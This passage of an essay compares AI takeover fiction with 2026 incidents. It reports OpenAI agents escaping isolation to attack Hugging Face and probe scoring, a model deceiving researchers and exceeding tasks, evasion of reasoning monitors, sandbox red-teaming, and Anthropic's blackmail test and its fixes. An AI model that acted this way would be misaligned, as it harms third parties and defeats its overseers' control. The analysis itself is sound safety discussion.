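In July 2026, OpenAI had to deal with the same four steps. It was testing the hacking skills of a large group of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

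| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access |
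| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training without internet access |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *Fortune*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the September incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits better with a pause a few days later.

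OpenAI clearly failed at the first two steps in July. The agents reached computers they should not have been able to reach, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attack caught OpenAI officials unaware. OpenAI didn't know there were any messages to read, although people could have read the agents' messages, unlike Forbin's printout. At a minute per message, 73 people could have read them all in two eight-hour days.

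A delay of a week would be disastrous in most of the stories. Branwen's Clippy takes about a week to go from its first sudden improvement to a successor a thousand times larger. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50-fold, so the company makes nearly a year's progress in a week. In July, though, there was no intelligence explosion. The agents broke out and cooperated but did not redesign themselves or train a successor, so they were no more capable at the end of the week than at the start.

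OpenAI has stopped work on its own systems, which counts against the assumption that operators never will. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company paused training to make the technology safer, and it paused again, more broadly, in September. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

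OpenAI's own explanation was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Either way, unlike Daniel Cliff, OpenAI was willing to hold back a model while competing fiercely with Anthropic.

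However, these were fairly easy tests of the third and fourth steps. The second pause lasted about a week, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the company shelved its predecessor. Nobody had to switch off anything the public depended on. The agents seem to have run on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them by ending the run. None of this shows that it could have stopped a system that had copied itself elsewhere, as Clippy does, or one that could retaliate, as Colossus does.

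The September incident also happened after OpenAI had spent weeks improving its defenses in response to the July attack. Fixing the known security holes was not enough, much as the Thought Police's list of exits was not enough for Daniel.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI then tried something close to Dyer's experiment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. During the exercise OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February but released updated versions only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. The exercise reverses the roles in Hogan's story, with machines attacking the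 defenses and people repairing them. This lets the builders find weaknesses before a model escapes by accident.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in October that during a pilot review earlier in the year they had found vulnerabilities the agents had missed. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

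OpenAI also wrote rules in advance, which is the first of the four steps. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The rules then call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The level is well chosen, because a model with this ability could probably also find flaws in the systems that confine it.

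The rule is weaker than an off switch, though, because OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also at that level, to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be harder to supervise than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. It is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Zvi notes that, for now, monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

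## What the machine does with its power

If nobody stops the machine, the ending depends on whose aims it carries out. In the stories of Clippy and Sable, the machine has aims that nobody chose, and humans go extinct. *AI 2027* has one ending of this kind and another in which a small group of people stays in charge. Other writers give the machine aims that people chose, but most still find many ways for things to go wrong.

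### Prime Intellect and the First Law

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, a computer follows a protective rule much further than its maker, Lawrence, expected. Lawrence builds his computers to obey the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

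Lawrence's early computers contain up to six million small processors, which are busy at most about 15% of the time because they have to wait for messages from one another. In the largest computer, nine tenths of the circuitry only carries these messages. ChipTec then offers him chips that use the Correlation Effect, a fictional quantum effect, to exchange signals instantly without wires. Lawrence expects at least a hundredfold gain, which is about right given these figures. Ending the waits would let each processor do up to 6.7 times as much work (1/0.15), and filling the freed circuitry with processors would give him ten times as many, for a total gain of up to 67 times.

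The new computer, Prime Intellect, has ten million of these chips. In *Technical Background*, Williams counts each chip as a thousand neurons and the brain as ten billion, so by his figures the machine is equivalent to about one human brain. After about a month, ChipTec threatens to take it apart because it will not kill anyone and so is of no use to the military. Prime Intellect tries to save itself by finding a commercial use for the Correlation Effect. Lawrence shows it some secret test data, and in less than a minute it works out a new theory of physics in which the same chips can move matter.

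Prime Intellect starts by lifting a briefcase, but the briefcase falls because Prime Intellect has forgotten about gravity. It then explores the neighbourhood and finds a hospital. A nurse there has just accidentally given an overdose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and dying of cancer. Prime Intellect can't let her die through inaction, although it doesn't yet know which organ is the liver. It restarts her heart and removes the morphine and the tumours, but finds that it can't keep her alive and study human biology at the same time.

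To get more capacity, Prime Intellect copies its processors throughout a crystal of silicon. About 20 minutes later it has a block a metre long that is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. Williams makes clear that this only extends the existing design, and that Lawrence could have done the same if ChipTec had given him another hundred million processors. But Prime Intellect can now make its own hardware, and similar blocks soon fill the square outside.

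The larger Prime Intellect reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everyone. The First Law then requires it to rescue the whole species. It replaces all the radioactive material on Earth with harmless atoms, which disarms every nuclear weapon. Later, in an event called the Change, it moves everybody into a simulated world so that nobody can come to harm, as TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* explains.

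The First Law has the same wording throughout. While Prime Intellect can only talk, the law makes it refuse to appear on television with Lawrence after a gunman opens fire in the studio. Once Prime Intellect controls matter, the same concern for safety makes it rebuild the world.

Lawrence tries to limit Prime Intellect. He adds one rule against altering people without their permission and another against interpreting their thoughts. He also tries to forbid it to change anyone's surroundings without permission, but Prime Intellect rejects this rule because it would have to stop treating Caroline. Soon afterwards it locks him out of its settings.

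The novel's worst event happens because Lawrence defined "human" in a way that leaves out aliens. When Prime Intellect finds 400 worlds with life on them, it shuts them all down because their inhabitants might one day threaten people. Lawrence calls this a very small risk of a very great harm, and a simple calculation shows why such a small risk can be enough. Suppose each world has as many inhabitants as Earth, and each alien counts for a fraction *w* of a human. Shutting the worlds down is then 400*w* times as bad as losing humanity, so it is justified only if the chance that the aliens would destroy humanity is greater than 400*w*. If *w* is a thousandth, the chance has to be above 40%. If *w* is zero, as it is for Prime Intellect, one chance in a trillion is enough.

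### A paradise with nothing to do

Nearly six hundred years after the Change, people can have almost anything they ask for. Caroline is young and healthy, but she is furious. She and others, called Death Jockeys, arrange to die painfully and have Prime Intellect bring them back. Some people have it stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never do anything else. Caroline says that being human requires something to fight, resist or work for, and that she hasn't been human since the Change.

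Williams himself makes a similar argument in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*. He writes that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy solving even a Rubik's Cube because solving it changes them. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. In *Technical Background*, Williams adds that spears break, so their makers always have another to make, while modern tools are supposed to finish a job permanently. Prime Intellect finishes every job, and Williams asks what people would do after the machine Good had looked forward to, the last invention they need ever make.

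The plot provides some evidence against Caroline. Lawrence lives alone on an artificial planet, and visitors must pass a test to reach him. Caroline builds a boat from parts of an abandoned spaceship, then sails and rows it about 6,000 kilometres in 186 days, thinking of almost nothing else. The simulated world evidently still contains things worth working for. Williams could reply that she cares only because she hopes to put right what Lawrence did, but people in the real world work hard at music and mathematics without risking their lives or overthrowing anybody.

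*Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) contrasts Williams with Greg Egan, who often imagines whole societies that find meaning in existence without death. Williams says he didn't really agree with the novel's bleak point when he wrote it, though he thinks it deserves consideration.

The novel ends with an argument about a number. Prime Intellect decides whether it must act by working out a ratio:

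action potential = harm from acting / harm from not acting

Prime Intellect has to act when the ratio falls below 1. When Caroline arrives, the ratio for undoing the Change is 4.6. She argues that everyone will eventually choose permanent pleasure and be as good as dead, so the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented. The ratio falls to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, and it falls to 1.002. He then asks for the pleasure treatment himself, the ratio falls to 0.999, and Prime Intellect breaks down. If its estimate of the harm from undoing the Change stayed the same, Caroline and Lawrence have persuaded it in a few minutes that keeping the Change is 4.6 times as harmful as it had thought.

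Caroline's argument depends on the word "everyone". If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of choosing permanent pleasure, 45% would have done so after 600 years and over 99% after 5,000. But some people might never want it, however long they lived. Prime Intellect doesn't raise this objection.

Caroline and Lawrence wake up young on an Earth with no other people. If this Earth is real, they have ended everyone else's world without asking. Their opinions carried extra weight because Prime Intellect paid special attention to Caroline and put Lawrence in a category of his own. Williams suggests that the empty Earth might be another simulation, in which Prime Intellect is still in charge and gives the couple the struggle they seem to need.

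### Friendship and ponies

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), an online novel by a writer who calls himself Iceman, draws on the children's television series *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro hires a games studio to make an official online game. The studio's head, an AI expert called Hanna, builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia, whom readers call CelestAI, and gives her a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies."

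CelestAI learns to upload people's minds into the game, which destroys their brains, and they live there as ponies in worlds she adapts to each of them. Her drive seems better than the First Law because it takes account of what each person wants, but its last four words, "through friendship and ponies", come from a contract for a toy range. As she turns the Earth and then other planets into computers, the terms of that contract come to govern life everywhere, and somebody who would be happiest as a human among other humans can't live that way.

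CelestAI may not upload anyone without consent. This protects people less than it seems to, because TV Tropes notes that she understands them well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. She can also ask again after a refusal, but nobody can go back after agreeing. If somebody had a 99% chance of refusing each weekly offer, their chance of still holding out after ten years would be about 0.5% (0.99⁵²⁰). As more people leave, civilisation collapses around those who stay, which makes each offer harder to refuse.

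Readers disagree about whether this is a happy ending. According to TV Tropes, some had to be told that the story is meant as cosmic horror rather than wish-fulfilment. A post also called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum about the fictional Eldraeverse, argues that the humans are extraordinarily lucky compared with most people who try to build a god, because most of them still exist as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves and get what they value. But it still recommends tighter rules on consent.

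The disagreement is partly about what to compare the ending with. It is wonderful compared with extinction, but much worse than what Hanna might have achieved by leaving out the ponies. It also matters whether an uploaded mind is the same person. If it is only a copy, CelestAI has killed nearly everyone and replaced them with contented ponies. TV Tropes also raises the question of what happened to other inhabited planets when she harvested them for materials. Even if the ending is happy for humans, it might be a disaster for the inhabitants of those planets.

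### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his non-fiction book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the machine does what its owners want. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, has built an AI system called Prometheus that is worse than people at many things but very good at programming AI systems. The team starts it one Friday morning in a guarded room, with no internet connection but a stored copy of much of the web. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by 10 a.m. and reaches version 10 by nightfall.

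The team first needs money for more computers. Prometheus does small online jobs that Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers to human workers, and earns about two dollars for every dollar the team spends on renting computers. The money nearly doubles every eight hours. If it doubled exactly, one dollar would become more than a billion in ten days. But the market for such jobs is too small for that, and the team finds that it can't earn more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention.

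The team chooses its next product partly for safety. Computer games would be profitable, but games are programs, and Prometheus could hide code in them to help it escape. The team therefore sells animated films and series, since a video file gives Prometheus much less opportunity to do this. After that, front companies sell Prometheus's inventions, which human engineers build from its designs.

The team uses the profits to found news channels, which win the public's trust with good reporting. Later it uses the channels to influence elections and promote lower taxes, smaller armies and cuts in public services. These policies all weaken governments. The team's companies take over much of the work that governments used to do, and eventually the team runs the whole planet.

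Life improves for many people along the way, and Tegmark ends the story by asking what the team's plan is. Nobody outside the team could answer that or vote the team out of power. Even if its members mean well, they may quarrel, change their minds or die. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody with worse intentions took over, a takeover within 70 years would be more likely than not.

Later in the book, Tegmark describes how Prometheus might escape by winning over one of its keepers, whose wife has recently died, with an offer to re-create her. In the main version, though, the confinement works, which is why the team ends up with so much power.

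### "The Last Question"

Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956) is much more peaceful. In 2061 two drunk technicians ask a giant computer, Multivac, whether people can ever reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. Multivac replies that it doesn't have enough data for a meaningful answer. Over trillions of years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply.

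Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do it quickly or well enough. Later versions each design the next one, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. But each version spends a million years or more collecting the data it needs to build a better one, while Prometheus gets through nine rounds of redesign in a day.

People change too, becoming immortal and leaving their bodies behind. As the last stars go out, their minds merge with the computer. When nothing else is left, the computer works out how to reverse entropy. There is nobody to tell, so it demonstrates the answer by saying "Let there be light", a line Williams quotes at the end of his essay on the singularity.

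Nobody is overthrown in Asimov's story, partly because the computer grows so slowly and partly because its job is only to answer people's questions. When it doesn't know an answer, it keeps saying so until it does. Prime Intellect, by contrast, operates on Caroline before it has learned any anatomy.

In both stories, people end up without bodies and inside a machine. Asimov writes that the merger is "somehow not a loss but a gain", but doesn't explain how, and Caroline would disagree. One ending is happy and the other unhappy partly because of how each author tells us to feel about it.

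Immortality also creates a practical problem in "The Last Question", where the population doubles every ten years. One official calculates that people will fill a thousand galaxies within a century of filling the first, a million within a thousand years, and the known universe within ten thousand. The first figure is right (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but the other two are far too long. Filling a million galaxies would take 200 years, and filling two trillion, a high estimate for the observable universe, would take about 410. Williams argues that immortal people would eventually need some form of "un-growth", such as gradually forgetting things, and that they would probably hate it.

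### Comparing the endings

| Story | Whose aims the machine carries out | How it gains power | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Its maker's, through a rule to protect people | It controls matter | Danger, and their place in the physical world |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Its maker's, within the terms of a toy contract | It persuades people to join it | Their bodies, and any life without ponies |
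| The Omega Team | Its owners' | Its owners buy companies and influence elections | Control of their governments |
| "The Last Question" | Those of everyone who asks it a question | People rely on it for trillions of years | Their separate identities, at the very end |

None of these machines hates anybody, unlike the computer AM in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which keeps five people alive to torture them. Williams says that Prime Intellect can't feel rage, envy or greed, and that its only very human emotion is curiosity. But a fictional disaster doesn't require malice. Prime Intellect shuts down 400 worlds because it cares about people and nobody told it to care about anyone else.

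Williams writes that the possible consequences of a mistake also grow in proportion to the power behind it. A machine that made ten decisions a day and got one in a million wrong would make a mistake about every 274 years. At a billion decisions a day, it would make a thousand mistakes a day. A mistake in the machine's goal is worse because it isn't random. A faulty definition of "human" affects every decision that involves an alien, and a more capable machine applies it more thoroughly.

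The Omega Team raises a different problem, which is who should own the machine and who can remove its owners. Even if the team's engineers had solved alignment completely, so that Prometheus wanted exactly what they wanted, the rest of the world would be no freer. It might be less free, because Prometheus would have no reason to refuse a cruel order. Prime Intellect at least protects everyone equally under the First Law, although it doesn't treat everyone's orders equally.

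### Power by assumption

A sceptic could object that these stories give the machine total power because their moral wouldn't follow otherwise. Williams admits that he had to assume a universe in which Prime Intellect's abilities were possible, so he treated the universe as a big computer. In his first outline, from 1982, people took a couple of thousand years to get from faster-than-light signals to controlling reality, but in the novel Prime Intellect needs less than a minute of thought and a few quick experiments. He expects a real AI to level off far below Prime Intellect, because even a superintelligence can't do what physics doesn't allow.

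*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) argues that no existing AI system resembles CelestAI, because developers don't give a system one goal that it then pursues by improving itself. It also claimed that none of the systems of the time were really agents, which is out of date. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued an aim for days, but nobody had written that aim down for them as Hanna does for CelestAI. Real mistakes of this kind may therefore be harder to find than Lawrence's, since there is no single definition to correct.

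One reply is that a thought experiment can be unrealistic if it isolates what we want to examine. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and the reader has to consider whether anyone would behave justly without the fear of getting caught. The question is still worth considering even though no such ring exists. In the same way, giving the machine unlimited power lets Williams ask whether we would really want a machine to protect us from all harm, which is hard to judge while every machine does it badly.

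This is a good defence of the question, but Williams makes Prime Intellect all-powerful and also has it act within minutes and lock out the only person who could correct it. If Lawrence could still change its settings, he would presumably restore the aliens, since he has spent years trying to persuade it to do so. The novel therefore makes a stronger case against giving a machine power that nobody can take back than against giving it power at all.

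The objection applies less to Tegmark's story, because companies already make films, sell inventions and influence elections, and Prometheus only has to do these things better than people can. The secrecy is the hardest part to believe, because a company that released one brilliant product after another with hardly any staff would soon attract the attention of competitors, tax authorities and intelligence agencies.

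## What the stories prove, and their effects on people and AI models

Tegmark's Omega Team takes over the world because Tegmark decided that it would. Each step may look reasonable, but the events are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such a plan would work. People often treat stories as evidence anyway. When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In 2007 he called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence.

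### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky complains that people remember *Terminator 2* as though it were a case from history, even though hardly anyone thinks it is a prophecy. When somebody suggests building a very intelligent machine, they respond as if such a machine had already caused a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Somebody cited Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the travellers, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. We can learn a little about what Vinge expected from how he wrote Tunç, but he may also have written him that way for the plot.

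The needs of a plot distort stories in fairly predictable ways. Bostrom has pointed out that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, which may be much more probable than a victory over an army of robots but wouldn't be much fun to watch. A careful reader could allow for that bias more easily than for the novelist's need to choose a single outcome at every point. A forecaster could give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%. If a story contains 20 independent yes-or-no details that we know nothing about, the chance that all of them are right is about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

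### Why added detail convinces people

Extra detail can make a story feel more probable even though it makes the story less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in a series of experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The best known concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. When another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the second.

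Two of the other experiments are closer to stories about AI. In April 1982, the researchers asked 245 students about events that might happen the following year. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.)

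Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

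Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. If the Soviet Union invaded Poland, a diplomatic break would be quite likely, and this higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole story.

Psychologists have disputed what the Linda problem shows. Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and people make the mistake much less often when asked about numbers of people rather than probabilities. The first objection doesn't apply to the forecasting experiments. As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as a diplomatic break without an invasion. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

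The same arithmetic applies to a takeover story. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader may agree with every step and feel that the whole plot is likely, but its probability is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). A version with only five of those steps would be more likely, at about 33%, but probably less convincing, because the reader would have more gaps to fill.

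Yudkowsky and Soares faced this problem when they wrote about Sable. On their book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable would then have become superintelligent almost at once, which they consider entirely plausible. They compare this to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. But they thought that "going too quickly would have made the scenario feel less plausible", so they wrote an especially slow and comprehensible version. This also let them show how many options an escaped AI would have.

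Given this admission, the three years between Sable's escape and its redesign are poor evidence for a slow takeoff, because they reflect what readers would accept as well as what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Sable's schemes are also only examples, so a flaw in one of them doesn't refute the book, and finding them all convincing doesn't confirm it.

### What a scenario can show

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) makes a different complaint, that films have made the subject harder to discuss seriously. Eden calls the films' versions of the singularity "pulp" singularities and says they are not scientific hypotheses. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Critics then attack these plots as though researchers had proposed them. But most researchers who worry about superintelligence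 expect the danger to come from machines' indifference to people rather than malice.

The complaint is fair of the films but less so of written fiction. Hogan's lunar computer nearly kills a survey team without knowing they are there, and Prime Intellect does its worst damage out of concern for people. Eden accepts that some science fiction has contributed greatly to our understanding of AI, and regards the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler and more rational than Skynet.

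A story can also show that something is possible. If somebody claims that a program without a body could never harm anyone, a single workable route, however improbable, disproves the claim. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios are useful for this purpose and for stimulating the imagination. But every step has to be possible in the real world. The lightning in Brown's "Answer", for example, doesn't show that a computer can defend its own switch.

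Writing out a scenario also exposes assumptions that a general argument leaves hidden. The summary "the AI escapes and becomes far more capable" omits the steps in between. Branwen's detailed version has to assume that a billion scattered devices can train a model together, and *AI 2027* has to assume that its models can learn research taste. These assumptions may be wrong, but readers can check them.

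Some critics doubt that such stories can be checked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that people who predict disaster have no standard argument or single text that an opponent could answer. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. Their objection is fair for stories whose writers disown the details, but it is much weaker against *AI 2027*, which gave dates and figures that its writers later graded.

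The best defence of takeover stories is that many different paths may lead to the same end. Tversky and Kahneman found that people who judge by scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways. Suppose there are 20 independent paths to a takeover, each with the same 11% chance as the ten-step story. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 90% (1 − 0.893²⁰), even though each story is probably false.

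The paths are unlikely to be independent, though. Every one of them might require that an AI system becomes far more capable than people and that it wants something its makers don't. If these two steps have an 80% chance each and only the other eight differ from path to path, the total falls to 62%. It could never rise above 64% (0.8²), however many paths there are. The probability of the ending therefore depends much more on whether Sable's aims would differ from its makers' than on how it would steal money.

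### Effects on readers and viewers

A story can change what people believe even if it proves nothing. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one of the few relevant experiments, which they also summarised for the politics website Good Authority. They studied the debate over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". They found that deep immersion in science fiction affected people's views, but superficial exposure made little difference.

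The finding about seeing a reference to a film is stronger than the one about watching films about robots for twenty years, because researchers can randomly choose who sees the reference before answering a question. They can't randomly assign decades of viewing, and people who choose to watch these films may differ from everyone else in other ways that affect their opinion of weapons.

Carpenter had earlier tested whether the name "killer robots" was frightening people. Support for the campaign was the same whether the question used that name or referred to banning fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons because the weapons are frightening, and that campaigners were channelling this fear rather than creating it. The result rules out the name as the cause of the fear but not the films, since most participants had probably known about the Terminator for years.

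Fiction can have measurable effects, though they may not be the expected ones. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. The experiments weren't about AI, but they suggest that anyone who wants to know the effect of a takeover story should measure it, because a guess based on the plot could easily be wrong.

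Most research on AI and fiction relies on surveys. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a national survey to test whether watching science fiction is associated with particular attitudes to AI, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that it is. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) looks at how news and entertainment are associated with people's estimates of AI development. Causation may run in either direction, since people who already find AI exciting or alarming may watch more films about it. Pintér (2026) reviewed the literature and concluded that fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI, but that its influence on the public is complex and depends strongly on context.

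None of these studies tests whether a story about an intelligence explosion changes how soon or how likely people think one is. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half the participants *AI 2027* and the other half a plain list of its main predictions, then asking both groups how likely the predictions are. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, the first group should give higher estimates, even though the story contains everything on the list and many more claims that could be false.

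### Leaders who cite fiction

Politicians and company heads often mention fiction when they talk about AI. Elon Musk acknowledged in an interview with *The Economist* that his ideas about AI's impact came from the novelist Iain M. Banks, according to the historian Niall Ferguson in *The Free Press*. Banks's Culture novels describe a society where superintelligent machines called Minds run almost everything and people live in great comfort.

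A reference like this doesn't by itself show that the fiction influenced anyone. Musk might have formed his views first and then found that Banks described them well. Even his own account is limited evidence, because people are often wrong about where their ideas came from. If Banks did influence him, Musk was selective about which ideas he adopted, since the Culture has no money and Musk is the richest man in the world.

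To show that a story influenced someone, we need some reason to think they would have acted differently without it. President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which has a rogue AI as its villain, before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden plenty more to worry about. But Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film came out, so he would probably have signed the order without seeing it.

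There is better evidence that *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, influenced President Reagan. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan saw the film and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film appears to have prompted Reagan's question, and people who had examined real computers answered it, which seems a sensible way for a leader to use fiction.

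Films may influence products as well as policies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" when the company introduced a new voice system for ChatGPT in May 2024. Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha in the film *Her*, then said that he had asked her the previous year to voice the system and that she had refused. OpenAI denied imitating her. The earlier request is much stronger evidence of influence than the post, because it shows that Altman was thinking of Johansson's voice before the product appeared.

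The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian research centre ICDS (2018), has said he is continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate on autonomous weapons. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. That can't be tested directly, so Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. In a blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she suggests that people in policy circles sometimes use science fiction to ease tension, since a joke about robots can soften an argument and remind opponents that they belong to the same group. She also notes that journalists and bloggers make most of the references to science fiction, while the campaigning organisations make few.

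### The blackmail test

AI models are trained on far more science fiction than any politician has read, and it may affect them more directly. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models in an invented company where the model could read and send email. The model learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic had deliberately given the models a motive and an opportunity, and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

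In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training Claude to be helpful and harmless. It might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. Or the safety training might not have covered the situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. They now think the third explanation is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model answers a user without using tools such as email.

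On this view, Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The different name seems to have separated the model from the character that Anthropic trained it to be. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation.

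Kutasov and colleagues then tried different kinds of extra training. Most of their experiments used models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of the test.

| Extra training | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
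| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | The same | 22% | About 3% |
| A set of those explanations nearly three times as large | The same | 22% | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who has an ethical dilemma | The same | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Anthropic's rules for Claude, with stories about well-behaved AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

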